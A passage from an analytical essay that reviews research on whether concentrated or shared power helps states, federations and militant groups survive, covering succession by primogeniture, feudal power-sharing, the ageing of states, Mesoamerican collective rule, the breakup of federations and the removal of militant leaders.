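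Primogeniture spread while Europe was becoming less violent, which could also explain why rulers were deposed less often under it. Kokkonen and Sundell cite a study in which murders of rulers fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. After they adjusted for the date, the hazard of deposition was still 75% lower under primogeniture than under election. Adjusting for religion, foreign threats, parliaments and the age of the state reduced the gap to 63%.

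Perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture. To reduce this problem, Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state with itself over time, so the estimate relies on the 12 states that changed their succession rule. The hazard of deposition was about two-thirds lower in the periods of primogeniture. Permanent differences between states such as Portugal and Serbia can't explain this result, but a king may have grown stronger for some other reason and then changed the law.

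Their coding may make new succession laws look slightly better than they were, because it counts a law only if at least one succession followed and the new monarch survived his first year. This excludes laws that nobody obeyed, but also laws that failed at the first attempt. A check based on long periods of primogeniture in practice gave much the same results.

Kokkonen and Sundell also found that monarchs succeeded by a brother were about four times as likely to have lost the throne by force as monarchs succeeded by a son. This finding is weaker than it looks because a usurper seldom hands the crown to his victim's son, so the deposition may explain who the successor was. They acknowledge that they could measure the successor only after the event.

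### Whether the kingdom lasts too

A lower risk of deposition means a lower *d*, the rate at which leaders leave. The effect on *q*, the chance that a leader's exit brings down the rest, depends on what happened when monarchs died naturally. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes these deaths as violent moments, with civil and international wars that lasted until a new monarch was established. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarizes a later study of 27 European monarchies, in which primogeniture was associated with fewer civil wars after these deaths and with longer dynasties. Primogeniture therefore probably lowered *q* as well.

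The evidence on whole states is less convincing. Kokkonen and Sundell list 19 states that used primogeniture throughout, of which 10 were still independent in 1800. All 11 states that kept to election or agnatic seniority had lost their independence by then, nine through conquest. But six of the 10 survivors were German or Austrian states that enter the data only in 1356 or later, so they had far less time to fail. Six of the 11 states that lost independence, among them Serbia and the Byzantine Empire, lay in the path of the Ottomans and might have fallen even with a different succession law.

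Primogeniture also created a way for states to end, because one person could inherit two crowns. Of the nine primogeniture states that lost their independence, only Mallorca was conquered. The others merged peacefully into larger monarchies, mostly through such inheritances, which served the ruling family very well even though they ended the separate state.

Primogeniture also had a military disadvantage. It gives the throne to the eldest son, however young or incompetent, whereas election and agnatic seniority tended to produce adults who could lead an army. For the first two or three centuries, monarchs under primogeniture were more likely than others to lose their thrones to foreign enemies, but after that they were less likely to. Kokkonen and Sundell suggest that internal peace gradually made their states stronger.

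A fixed rule of succession can remove much of the weakness of one-person rule, but only by taking the choice of successor away from the ruler. Montesquieu complained that the Russian throne was unsteady because the tsar could name anyone he liked as his successor. A monarch under primogeniture may control taxes, war and appointments, but he can't reward a favourite with the succession or keep rivals uncertain about who will inherit.

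The pattern seems to continue in the few absolute monarchies that remain. Kokkonen and Sundell studied 44 monarchs who came to power after 1900 in nine of these countries. Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco use primogeniture, and none of their monarchs had lost the throne by force. Each of the other six countries had deposed at least one. Nine countries are too few to separate the effect of the succession rule from the effects of oil, foreign protection or luck.

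### Kings, sultans and barons

Rulers can also keep their thrones by sharing the military power that could be used to overthrow them. *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compared how long rulers lasted in Christian Western Europe and the Muslim world before 1500. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but European kings later came to rule longer than Muslim sultans.

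Blaydes and Chaney trace the difference to how rulers raised armies. As Blattman summarizes the argument, European kings could not afford mercenaries after the fall of Rome, so they relied on landed nobles to fight for them. When a king abused his power, the nobles had enough soldiers to make him accept limits, which made their property safer. Sultans, who had inherited more capable bureaucracies through conquest, could pay for slave soldiers from abroad, known as mamluks, so local landowners had little to bargain with.

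Arming his barons can make a king safer. In a simple model in the study's *Online Appendix*, the military controls a fixed share of the land whatever the sovereign does. If that share is 10%, the throne controls nearly everything, and a general has a great deal to gain by seizing it. If the share is 50%, a baron has less to gain by rebelling, and he risks his own secure estate.

Modern dictators often gain time in office by taking personal control of the soldiers instead of sharing power. This may be compatible with the finding that sharing power helped earlier rulers stay in office. Sharing power may protect a ruler only when the people he shares it with can count on keeping it. A general whom the dictator can dismiss at any time has little to lose by rebelling, unlike a baron who could pass his land to his son.

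Kokkonen and Sundell's data cast doubt on Blaydes and Chaney's claim that parliaments were the main source of further stability once feudalism had spread. Across states, monarchs with a parliament had about half the risk of being deposed. But when Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state only with itself over time, that difference disappeared, while the benefit of primogeniture remained. Some states may have been stable for reasons that also led them to have parliaments.

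A substantial benefit from parliaments is still possible, because the within-state estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95% range from 0.6 to 1.8 times the hazard without a parliament. The measure is also crude, because it records only whether a parliament met at least once in a given century. And primogeniture can't explain how the European trend began, since reigns started to lengthen hundreds of years before it became widespread in the twelfth century.

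The meaning of "feudal" is also disputed, as *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy* discusses. If landholding and military service varied greatly between kingdoms, a comparison between Europe and the Muslim world can't show which arrangement mattered. The two regions also differed in their marriage customs. A sultan with several wives might leave many sons with similar claims to the throne, which would shorten reigns even if he raised his army the same way a French king did.

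### The ageing of states

Long reigns do not guarantee long-lived states, and most early states have no reliable list of rulers. Researchers have instead collected the dates when states began and ended. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) used such dates to estimate how a state's risk of ending changes with age. The data covered 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

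A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then levelled off, whereas a human's risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years. An earlier study of 42 empires found that an empire's age had no effect on its risk of ending.

This is the reverse of the pattern in companies, where young organizations are most at risk. Hidden differences between states would make them seem safer with age, so a rising hazard is fairly strong evidence of ageing if the records are complete.

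Short-lived states are probably underrepresented in the historical record. A kingdom that lasted 15 years in 1500 BC may have left no inscriptions or datable ruins. If half of the states that ended within fifty years are missing from the record, the risk of a state ending will appear to rise with its age even if it is constant.

The dataset's inclusion rules may add to this problem. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, included only states whose institutions could function without relying on the ruler's charisma. An empire that fell apart when its conqueror died might therefore not count as a state. Excluding such empires would make young states look less likely to collapse, and it would remove the cases in which a state collapsed because it depended on one person.

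The dataset also excludes city-states and leaves out Venice, a republic that lasted for centuries. Its broad definition of an ending includes the fall of one Chinese dynasty to another and Rome's change from republic to empire, which itself centralized power. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, a Bangladesh Post article by Kemp and his coauthors, reports that the ageing trend still held when dynasties were excluded, and that dynasties tended to be shorter-lived than other states, often because of succession disputes.

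Scheffer and colleagues mention environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions as possible causes of ageing, but they did not test which was responsible. The dates alone can't show whether centralized states aged faster than others.

### Reading the form of rule from ruins

Archaeologists have tried to answer that question in Mesoamerica, which covers the southern two-thirds of Mexico and neighbouring parts of Central America. Sixteenth-century texts describe both powerful kings and governments run by councils or joint rulers. Researchers note which kinds of buildings, burials and taxes went with each, then look for the same signs in older cities that left few or no texts.

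Feinman and Carballo (2018), in *Collaborative and Competitive Strategies in the Variability and Resiliency of Large-Scale Societies*, scored 26 cities in this way. A city earned up to one point for each of three features:

- **Economy:** the government lived off local taxes and staple goods, and not off luxury trade or war booty.
- **Leadership:** rulers were "faceless", with no lavish royal tombs or portraits.
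- **Architecture:** plazas and temples open to the public mattered more than palaces.

A total of 3 meant the most collective rule. Teotihuacan scored 3, while Palenque, a Maya city with divine kings, scored 0. Feinman and Carballo compared the scores with the length of each city's apogee, the period when its population was at or near its height, leaving out late cities that the Spanish conquest cut short. The apogee lasted 525 years on average in cities scoring 2 or more, and 311 years in those scoring 1 or less. The correlation between score and duration was 0.59.

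That looks like a large advantage for shared rule, but their city-by-city figures show a different picture within each period.

| Period | Collective cities (score 2–3): average apogee | Less collective cities (score 0–1): average apogee |
|---|---|---|
| Preclassic (1200 BC–AD 100) | 625 years (4 cities) | 300 years (2 cities) |
| Classic (AD 100–600) | 680 years (5 cities) | No cities |
| Epiclassic and Late Classic (AD 600–900) | 250 years (2 cities) | 300 years (6 cities) |
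| Postclassic (AD 900–1500) | 317 years (3 cities) | 400 years (1 city) |

The collective cities lasted longer only in the earliest period, which includes just two less collective cities, both Olmec centres on the Gulf Coast. After AD 600, the collective cities lasted slightly less time. Much of the overall gap is because early cities tended to be both collective and long-lived. Each row has too few cities to show that shared rule made no difference, but the data don't support Carballo and Feinman's claim in *Archaeology Is Flipping the Script on What We Know About Ancient Mesoamerica* that cooperative governments were more resilient than despotic ones.

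A later study, *Sustainability and duration of early central places in prehispanic Mesoamerica* (Feinman, Carballo and colleagues, 2023), largely avoids mixing periods because the 24 centres it compares all rose to regional leadership between 1000 and 300 BC. They remained the main settlements of their regions for just over 600 years on average, ranging from 200 years to 1,300 at Monte Albán, in the Valley of Oaxaca. More collectively governed centres again tended to last longer. But nearly all the centres were collective, and the two that scored as least collective were again on the Gulf Coast, so the effect of the form of rule is hard to separate from that of the region.

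Other conditions seem to have mattered at least as much. Centres with no rival nearby lasted over two centuries longer on average, and they included every centre that lasted more than 700 years. Centres with hillside terraces, where neighbours had to maintain shared walls and drains together, also tended to last longer. Monte Negro was a compact hilltop town with terraces, much like Monte Albán, and its leadership also appears to have been collective, but it lasted only 200 years as a centre. It had competitors within 25 to 30 kilometres, few farming villages around it, and several separate clusters of public buildings where Monte Albán had one main plaza.

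It is hard to judge how reliable the scores are. A ruler without a portrait may still have had absolute power, and people may have gathered in a large open plaza to obey rather than to deliberate. The discovery of a single royal tomb could change a city's score. Tres Zapotes, on the Gulf Coast, scored 2.5 in the 2018 study, but after new research it had one of the two lowest scores in the 2023 sample. Feinman and Carballo assigned the scores themselves and already held the theory they were testing, although they published each score so that other archaeologists could dispute it.

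A single score also hides changes over time. The Maya city of Copán scored 0, but its inscriptions and buildings show that a defeat led the monarchy to share power for a while. After a rival city captured and killed the thirteenth king, the fourteenth governed more by consensus with the aristocracy, and a council house became the centre of his government. The fifteenth king went back to glorifying the dynasty. Monte Albán, by contrast, moved towards more individual rule as its regional dominance broke up. This shift could have been a cause of the city's decline or a response to it.

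### Better government and harder falls

Written records allow a more direct comparison. In *Moral Collapse and State Failure*, Blanton, Feinman and colleagues (2020) scored 30 premodern states from around the world on whether each provided public goods, could hear complaints and punish corrupt officials, and had leaders who accepted limits on their power. They then measured how long the main features of each regime's policies lasted.

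The better-governed states lasted 166 years on average and the more autocratic ones 152, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Autocratic states had more tax rebellions, factional violence and succession crises. Since they lasted about as long, each crisis was probably less likely to end the state.

The two groups differed more in what happened after they declined. Blanton and colleagues could compare the declines of 19 states. Most of the better-governed ones suffered a major collapse, losing population and farming across the whole territory, while the fall of an autocratic state more often did only minor damage. Blanton and colleagues suggest that good governments had tied their regions together with roads and markets, so people depended on connections that weakened when the state fell. Better-governed states also tended to have larger populations and more commerce, so they had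 more to lose.

The study examines four high-scoring states in detail: Ming China, the Mughal Empire, Rome at its height and the Republic of Venice. Three had emperors, so good government in this sense is not the same as shared control. In all four, according to Blanton and colleagues, decline began when the top leaders abandoned the principles that had earned them the public's trust. This is a familiar risk of central control, though they call the failure inexplicable. An emperor can maintain honest courts and fair taxes for a whole country, but if his grandson neglects them, no one has the authority to overrule him. Leaders who share power can fail in the same way, as Venice's did.

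### Goliath's curse

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who compiled the dataset of state lifespans, gives a broader explanation of why states fall. He calls societies built on hierarchy and domination "Goliaths". According to his publisher, Penguin, the book argues that inequality, extractive institutions, corruption and over-expansion brought down every one of them. Extractive institutions take wealth from most people to benefit a few. Those few then compete over the wealth, and everyone else has less reason to defend the state.

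Kemp also argues that collapse is often less terrible than the surviving records suggest, because the elites who wrote them had the most to lose. According to a review of the book in The Tyee (2025), he claims that people ate better and grew taller after the Western Roman Empire fell. Blanton and colleagues likewise found that the end of an autocratic state often did limited damage, although they counted Rome at its height among the better-governed states.

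The reviews mostly praise the book, but some have reservations. Insights' *5000 Years of Civilisation Laid Bare* calls it repetitive. The Tyee notes that much of the analysis comes from the historian Peter Turchin, who sees danger in competition within the elite and a widening gap between rich and poor. This matters for centralization because too many powerful people competing is a different problem from having one person in charge.

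The thesis is also difficult to test with Kemp's own data. He defines a state as a set of centralized institutions that coercively extract resources from a population. By that definition every state in the dataset was extractive, and every premodern one in the ageing study ended, so the data can't show that extraction was the cause. To test the thesis properly, researchers would need to measure how extractive each state was and check whether the most extractive ended sooner. Blanton and colleagues came closest to this with their comparison, and they found almost no difference in lifespan.

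Kemp's defenders could reply that lifespan depends partly on enemies and weather, and that extraction determines whether a state survives them. Tim Kohler, one of the archaeologists behind the ageing study, told Washington State University that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether they bring it down. That is plausible for a drought but less so for Cuicuilco, a city in central Mexico with the highest possible score for collective rule, which declined after 700 years amid volcanic eruptions and the rapid growth of nearby Teotihuacan.

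Extractive hierarchies have been durable as a form of government, even if individual ones are fragile. The Tyee notes that Kemp's Goliaths revive and evolve after they fall. No Chinese dynasty of the past two millennia lasted much longer than 300 years, but new dynasties kept rebuilding imperial rule until 1912.

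## Federations and unitary states

When a federation breaks up, the state disappears and its provinces survive as countries, which is nearly the opposite of what happened when a Chinese dynasty fell. A federation's constitution guarantees regional governments powers of their own, while regional governments in a unitary state have only the powers that the central government chooses to give them. Federations are therefore less centralized, at least on paper, and the strongest evidence that they break up more easily than unitary states comes from the communist federations.

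### The communist federations

Hughes (2017), in *Federalism in Eastern Europe*, counts three federal communist states in the region and six unitary ones. All three federations, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, broke up between mid-1991 and the end of 1992. Five of the unitary states changed their regimes but kept their borders, and the sixth, East Germany, merged with West Germany. If three of the nine states had broken up at random, the chance that they would be exactly the three federations would have been 1 in 84.

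Bunce (1999) argues in *Peaceful versus Violent State Dismemberment* that federal structure explains which communist states broke up. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia were all federations of republics, most of them named after a particular nation, and the new countries followed the republics' borders. The unitary states also went through the collapse of communist rule, but they did not split.

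The unitary states were also less diverse. Romania and Bulgaria are the best comparisons, because they had Hungarian and Turkish minorities with real grievances but no regional governments. Those minorities were a small part of the population, however, whereas about half of Soviet citizens were not Russian. Diversity therefore probably explains some of the apparent effect of federalism.

The federations had also lasted for decades, the Soviet Union for 69 years. For most of that time the Communist Party controlled the republics from Moscow, so the country was federal in law but highly centralized in practice. *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism* points out that communist regimes in Asia and Latin America survived chiefly because they never liberalized as the Soviet Union did under Mikhail Gorbachev. This is compatible with Bunce's argument, because liberalization may explain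 when the Soviet Union broke up, while the existence of the republics may explain why it split along their borders.

### How a republic becomes a country

In *Where Nation-States Come From* (2007), the political scientist Philip Roeder argues that almost every successful independence movement first had a segment-state, his term for a territory set aside for a particular people, so that independence was merely an "administrative upgrade". *From Segmentation to Dissolution* (Burazer, 2015) sets out the steps in this process.

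The process starts inside the region, where the politicians who run a republic can use its schools, its ceremonies and the jobs it hands out to promote one national identity and deny support to rival ones, including loyalty to the larger state. This can work without turning everyone into a nationalist, as long as no other group in the republic can match them.

Bargaining then narrows to the leaders of the republic and those of the centre. Disputes over taxes, language and investment become a single dispute over who decides, in which any gain for the republic is a loss for the centre. Regional leaders have reason to keep raising their demands, since rivals at home may outbid them and a concession to one republic encourages the others to ask for the same. A republic that collects taxes can also withhold them to press its demands. Each republic would like the others to pay for the common state,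 and as more of them withhold taxes, the centre has fewer resources to reward or punish any of them.

By then the republic can govern on its own. It already has a parliament to declare independence, officials to carry it out and a boundary that foreign governments can recognize. A movement without a regional government has to find leaders, build an administration and agree on borders, often while fighting.

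Yugoslavia decentralized the most. Its republics gained their own territorial defence forces after 1968 and much more power under a new constitution in 1974. After its longtime leader, Josip Broz Tito, died in 1980, the central leadership became a set of committees in which each republic and province had an equal vote. According to Bunce, the central government soon had to work through the republics to collect revenue and carry out nearly any policy. When Slovenia left in 1991, it occupied border posts and customs offices, and its defence force fought the federal army.

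Roeder also tested the argument worldwide. Burazer reports that 153 of the 177 new states of the twentieth century (86%) had been segment-states. Among 658 ethnic groups in the second half of the century, those with a segment-state were about twice as likely to cause a crisis over statehood. Having a segment-state was the best predictor of such a crisis, though it mattered mainly for small groups, since large groups could cause a crisis without a segment-state.

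The 86% is a share of new states, so it doesn't measure how often segment-states break away. Roeder's survival data cover 336 pairs of a segment-state and the larger state it belonged to, with 13,664 yearly observations. If all 153 successes are among those pairs, more than half of the segment-states never became independent, and the average chance of becoming independent was about 1.1% a year.

Of the 191 states that emerged or re-emerged after 1815, 118 did so through decolonization. A colony had its own administration, but its people usually had no say in the government in London or Paris, so its independence is better evidence about empires than about power-sharing.

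Roeder's estimates support this distinction. Where the people of a segment-state had a separate status but no part in central politics, secession was about 17 times as likely as in fully inclusive democracies. Self-government in a country halfway between autocracy and democracy multiplied the chance of secession by about 39. The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia were in roughly that condition in 1990. So regional government seems most likely to lead to secession when the centre excludes the region's people or is in transition, and much less likely to do so in a settled democracy.

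### Federations with one dominant region

In *Divided We Stand* (2004), Hale studied what distinguishes federations that collapse from those that survive. He listed the states since the Second World War that were at least partly democratic and had a federal system with one or more ethnic regions. He counted a state as collapsed if it lost control of more than half its minority regions for a year, or if a civil war suspended normal government for that long.

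He found that the federations that collapsed all had a core region, one that holds a majority of the population or exceeds the next largest region by at least 20% of the national total. Seven of the 14 federations with a core region collapsed, and none of the 13 without one did. If the cases were independent, all seven collapses would fall in the first group by chance about once in 260 tries. But they are not fully independent, since three were communist federations that collapsed around the same time and Nigeria appears several times.

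A core region is dangerous because its government can rival the central one. That government can claim to speak for much of the country, and the centre can hardly risk suppressing it. Smaller regions doubt any promise the centre makes to them, because the core region may be able to force the centre to break it. People in the core region can also easily imagine doing without the rest of the country. In the Soviet Union, the Russian republic under Boris Yeltsin declared itself sovereign in June 1990 and then challenged Soviet authority on its own territory.

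Bunce describes the same republic as institutionally weak. For most of the Soviet period it had no communist party, secret police or academy of sciences of its own, and Yeltsin complained that it had no army to defend its sovereignty. Both accounts can be right if an elected government with a claim to half the country could paralyse the central government even with few institutions of its own.

Nigeria and Russia can each be compared with an earlier federation. Nigeria's Northern Region held about 55% of the population when the First Republic fell in 1966, and civil war followed. The government divided the country's four regions into twelve states in 1967. Coups ended later republics, but the country did not break up. Post-Soviet Russia, where ethnic Russians live in dozens of regions, survived the same economic and political upheaval that ended the Soviet Union, despite a war in Chechnya.

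Later events fit the theory less well. Hale noted that no federation with a core region had lasted nearly twenty years. Belgium, Bosnia and Tanzania, which he considered too young to count for much, have now each passed thirty. Serbia and Montenegro, another young survivor on his list, split in 2006, which would raise the number of collapses to eight of 14. His method also overstates the danger of core regions, because he counts the Soviet Union as a federation only from 1990, when it held regional elections, and so leaves out the decades in which it had the same dominant republic and remained intact.

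In a wider count with broadly similar results, Anderson's *Ethnofederalism* (2014) found that ethnic federations had succeeded more often than not since 1945. His summary for Global Observatory, *For Ukraine and Iraq, the Case for Ethnofederalism* (2014), lists 41 of them, ten of which had failed. The 41 include non-democracies and unitary states with a single autonomous region.

| Count by | Type of federation | Cases | Collapsed or failed |
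|---|---|---|---|
| Hale | With a core region | 14 | 7 |
| Hale | Without a core region | 13 | 0 |
| Global Observatory | A homeland for every major group | 12 | 8 |
| Global Observatory | Largest group divided among several regions | 8 | 0 |
| Global Observatory | Unitary state with an autonomous region | 21 | 2 |

The failed federations had about five regions on average, and the successful ones had about 22. Anderson also reports that no truly democratic ethnic federation has failed, with Serbia and Montenegro a partial exception. Czechoslovakia appears to contradict this, since it held free elections in 1990 and 1992 before it split.

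Long-lived federations mostly fit this pattern. Switzerland dates from 1848, and its German-speaking majority lives in many cantons. India redrew its states largely along language lines in 1956 but divided its Hindi speakers among several of them. India has faced revolts in Kashmir and Assam, and neither set off a general collapse.

The worst crisis in the United States followed state lines, even though the country is not an ethnic federation. Eleven state governments declared secession in 1860 and 1861, and the federal government fought a four-year war to bring their states back. The American and Swiss constitutions replaced looser unions that had worked badly, so neither country is evidence that federations last longest when the central government is weakest.

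### Autonomy and regional parties

Brancati (2006), in *Decentralization*, found evidence that decentralization had opposing effects on ethnic conflict and secessionism in thirty democracies between 1985 and 2000. It directly reduced both by giving groups control over their own affairs, but indirectly increased both by encouraging regional parties, which compete for votes in one part of the country and gain from emphasizing how it differs from the rest.

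The net effect therefore depends on how strong those regional parties become. If a minority's voters mostly support national parties, autonomy can settle disputes over schools or language without creating an organization that depends on new disputes. But a country can't easily get this calming effect without also strengthening regional parties. In a later article on 37 democracies from 1945 to 2002, Brancati found that decentralization strengthens regional parties in national legislatures, even after controlling for the strength of regional divisions and for electoral rules.

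The result is less hopeful for Europe since the mid-1990s, where *Does Fiscal Federalism Deter or Spur Secessionist Movements?* found that regions with more autonomy were more likely to vote for secessionist parties. Governments often grant autonomy because a region already has a strong separatist movement. This would produce the same correlation, though the study tries to correct for it.

Secessionists can also win votes without achieving secession. Quebec's separatist provincial government held a referendum on sovereignty in 1995 and lost by about one percentage point. Without a provincial government, there might have been no referendum. But the vote also gave separatists an alternative to revolt, and Quebec remains part of Canada.

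### Why states become federal

According to Global Observatory, 31 of the 41 ethnic federations were formed after unitary government had failed, usually after ethnic conflict. A simple comparison with unitary states can therefore make ethnic federalism look harmful even if it helps.

Suppose that 20 of 100 countries face serious separatism. Ten of the 20 become federations, and three of these break up. The other ten stay unitary, and five break up. The 80 calm countries are all unitary and all survive. In this example, federalism cuts a troubled country's risk of breaking up from 50% to 30%, yet 30% of all federations break up, compared with under 6% of all unitary states.

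Anderson's *Ethnofederalism and the Management of Ethnic Conflict* (2016) tried to avoid this problem by comparing different systems within the same country. He found that federalism had mostly succeeded where other arrangements had failed, and that where it failed, no alternative could plausibly have worked. The first finding is probably a little too favourable, because a country that adopts federalism at the end of a civil war is at its worst point and would likely improve somewhat under any constitution.

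Yugoslavia began in 1918 as a unitary kingdom. Burazer recounts how disputes between Serb and Croat politicians led to a shooting in parliament in 1928 and then a royal dictatorship. The kingdom granted the Croats a self-governing territory in 1939, two years before Germany invaded and the state disappeared. The postwar federation lasted 46 years, twice as long as the kingdom. The comparison is rough, since foreign conquest ended only the kingdom, but it doesn't support the idea that a unitary Yugoslavia would have held together.

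Attempts to take power back can also drive regions out. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners staged a coup to stop a treaty that would have given the republics more power. The coup collapsed within three days, most of the remaining republics declared independence, and in December Russia and two other republics declared that the union no longer existed. The coup hastened a break-up that had already begun, since Lithuania had declared independence the year before.

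In Yugoslavia, the pressure to recentralize came from Serbia. It had 42% of the population and a full set of institutions, but no more votes at the centre than any other republic. Serbia's leaders wanted a stronger central state or, failing that, a larger Serbia, and the federal army largely came to serve their aims. Bunce contrasts them with the Russian and Czech leaders, who could accept the old borders between the republics because a smaller state still gave them power and faster economic reform. The Soviet and Czechoslovak armies stayed out of the final settlement, and those two federations ended peacefully.

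Ethiopia is an even clearer case. In 1962 it abolished the self-government of Eritrea, a territory federated with it. A war of about thirty years followed, and Eritrea became independent in 1993. But recentralization doesn't always break up a country. Indonesia scrapped its federal system in 1950, within a year of adopting it, and Cameroon did so after about eleven years. Both countries survived, perhaps because their regional governments hadn't had time to become strong enough to resist.

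### What survives a break-up

The three communist federations all dissolved, but their republics survived and gained power. All 23 republics (fifteen Soviet, six Yugoslav and two Czechoslovak) are now independent countries. Whether these institutions lasted therefore depends on whether we count federations or republics.

Some of the republics' rulers also benefited from the breakup. Nursultan Nazarbayev became head of Kazakhstan's Communist Party in 1989 and stayed in power as the country's president until 2019. Russia and the Czech Republic converted many of the old Soviet and Czechoslovak central institutions into their own, so parts of the central governments also outlived the federations.

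The fall of a unitary government usually leaves the state in place. Poland, Hungary and Romania had new leaders and new rules by 1990, but each kept its borders and much of its civil service. Their communist regimes lasted no longer than those of the federations, but the states survived because they contained no republics ready to replace them.

A regional government with its own budget, police and elected leaders has a lower *a* in the earlier formula, because it can survive the collapse of the central government. The same features raise the federation's *a*, because they make leaving less risky for each region. A count of failed federations measures only the second effect.

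India's parliament can redraw or abolish a state by ordinary law, without the state's consent, and the union has outlasted several of its states. Parliament created Telangana out of part of Andhra Pradesh in 2014 over the objections of the state's legislature, and in 2019 it turned Jammu and Kashmir from a state into two territories under central control.

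## Militant groups that lose their leaders

A militant group's local units may be able to fight on without their leader, much as a republic with its own parliament can outlive the federation above it. Governments have killed or captured hundreds of militant leaders. These losses come close to a direct test of *q*, the chance that a leader's exit ends the organization, because the groups did not choose to lose their leaders. The test is less clean than the sudden death of a firm's founder, since governments decide whom to pursue and may succeed mostly when a group is already in trouble. The main studies of "leadership decapitation", as researchers call it, reach opposite conclusions.

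### How often a group ends with its leader

In *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), Bryan Price followed 207 terrorist groups from 65 countries between 1970 and 2008. Groups that had lost a leader were between 3.6 and 6.7 times as likely to end as those that had not, depending on how long he assumed the effect of losing a leader lasted. He counted a group as having ended at its last attack if it made no more in the next two years, and he left out most groups that had made fewer than four attacks or had killed nobody.

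The effect faded with time. In the model that allows for this, losing a leader multiplies a group's hazard rate by

*e^(2.17 − 0.073 × t)*

where *t* is in years. The multiplier starts at 8.8 and falls to about 4.2 after ten years and 2 after twenty. Price concludes that a loss may have no effect at around twenty years, presumably because the estimate is too uncertain by then, since the formula itself doesn't reach 1 until about year thirty. He describes *t* sometimes as the group's age and sometimes as the time since the loss. These are different claims: old groups may cope better with a new loss, or all groups may gradually recover from an old one.

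A large multiplier does not imply a large *q*. Of the 131 groups that lost a leader, 40 (about 30%) ended within two years. The average group lasted about 16 years, so about 12% would have ended in any two-year period anyway, which leaves about 18 percentage points that could be due to the loss. The 131 groups lost 204 leaders in total, so *q* for a single loss is probably below 18%. By this rough estimate, losing a leader is no more likely to end a terrorist group than a founder's death is to close a young American company.

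In *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), RAND political scientist Patrick Johnston tried to separate the effect of losing a leader from the circumstances in which governments target one. He compared successful attempts to remove guerrilla leaders with failed ones, reasoning that luck often determines which succeed. One Chechen leader, for example, escaped because his travel plans changed. Of the 118 attempts Johnston found in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003, 46 succeeded. A campaign was about 27 percentage points more likely to end in the year of a successful attempt than in the year of a failed one. About 9% of campaigns ended in an average year, and failed attempts had no detectable effect on that rate.

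Successful and failed attempts to remove leaders looked alike on most of the traits Johnston checked, such as the country's income and terrain. But he points out that a leader's own followers sometimes supply the intelligence that governments use to find him. Followers are presumably more willing to do that when the group is already falling apart, and in those cases the group's decline would contribute to the government's success as well as result from it.

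Jenna Jordan, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, has argued since 2009 that removing leaders seldom works. Her paper *When Heads Roll* examined 298 incidents from 1945 to 2004, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. A summary quoted in The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011) reports that 53% of the groups that lost leaders fell apart, compared with 70% of those that kept them. Jordan's *Leadership Decapitation* (2019) extended the count to 1,276 incidents and found that losing a leader had no significant effect on a group's survival. Larger, older, Islamist and separatist groups were the least likely to fall apart, and the most active groups became more active afterward.

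| Study | Leaders lost | Period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's 2009 paper | 298 incidents | 1945–2004 | Groups that lost no leader | 53% fell apart, against 70% |
| Price | 204 | 1970–2008 | Groups that had not yet lost a leader | 3.6–6.7 times as likely to end |
| Johnston | 46 | 1975–2003 | 72 failed attempts | 27 points more likely to end that year |
| Jordan's 2019 book | 1,276 incidents | 1970–2016 | Groups that lost no leader | No significant effect on survival |

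### Why the studies disagree

The 2009 percentages are a poor guide to cause and effect, because a group has to last long enough to lose its leader. Suppose that 50 of 100 groups fall apart in their first year whatever happens, the other 50 last for decades, and governments need three years to find a leader. Only the durable groups will then lose leaders, so losing a leader will seem to protect a group even if it has no effect. Price largely avoids this problem by accounting for when each loss happened. The simple percentages in his data also show the opposite pattern, with about 71% of the groups that had lost a leader gone by 2008, compared with 58% of the rest.

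The studies also define an ending differently. Johnston counts a campaign as over when violence falls below a minimum level, but the organization behind it can survive. In 1971 Sri Lanka captured Rohana Wijeweera, the leader of a communist movement called the JVP. His subordinates failed to carry out his plans, and their revolt collapsed. The JVP revolted again in 1987, and the government defeated it after capturing him in 1989. He died in custody, but the JVP later returned as a political party and gave up armed revolution. Its leader won Sri Lanka's presidency in 2024. A researcher who dated the JVP's end to its last attack would leave out the three decades that followed.

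Jordan's earlier test gave a group two years to collapse after losing its leader, which Price considered too strict. Jordan (2012) replied in *Article Review 15* that if a group ends ten years after the loss, something else may have ended it. Her argument is stronger than Price's for estimating *q*, although losing a leader can also weaken a group slowly, much as the larger Norwegian startups shrank after their founders died.

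The studies also differ in whom they count as a leader. Price and Johnston included only the people at the top. Jordan objected that governments also pursue lower ranks, and her later count of incidents is more than six times as large as Price's, presumably because it includes those ranks. Including them makes sense for judging a government's policy but not for measuring *q*. According to NDU Press (2023), the leadership of Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, had survived 81 such incidents. If each had carried even a 5% chance of ending the organization, its chance of surviving them all would have been below 2%. Either *q* was tiny or most of those people were not leaders on whom Hamas depended.

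Jordan and Price agree that removing a leader does little to a group more than twenty years old. Johnston did not find that the effect weakened with age. In campaigns that had lasted more than ten years, the advantage of a successful attempt to remove a leader was if anything larger, but that comparison rests on 27 observations. Jordan suspects that Johnston would have seen the effect weaken if he had looked separately at the oldest groups.

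Deaths from illness or accident provide a check on these findings because governments did not choose their timing. Price recorded either 11 or 16 such deaths (the article gives both numbers), and none of the groups ended in the year its leader died. Over the longer run, these groups were about 2.5 times as likely to end as others, though the estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Several of the leaders had long illnesses, which gave their groups time to prepare a successor, so these deaths may show how well groups cope with an expected loss rather than a sudden one.

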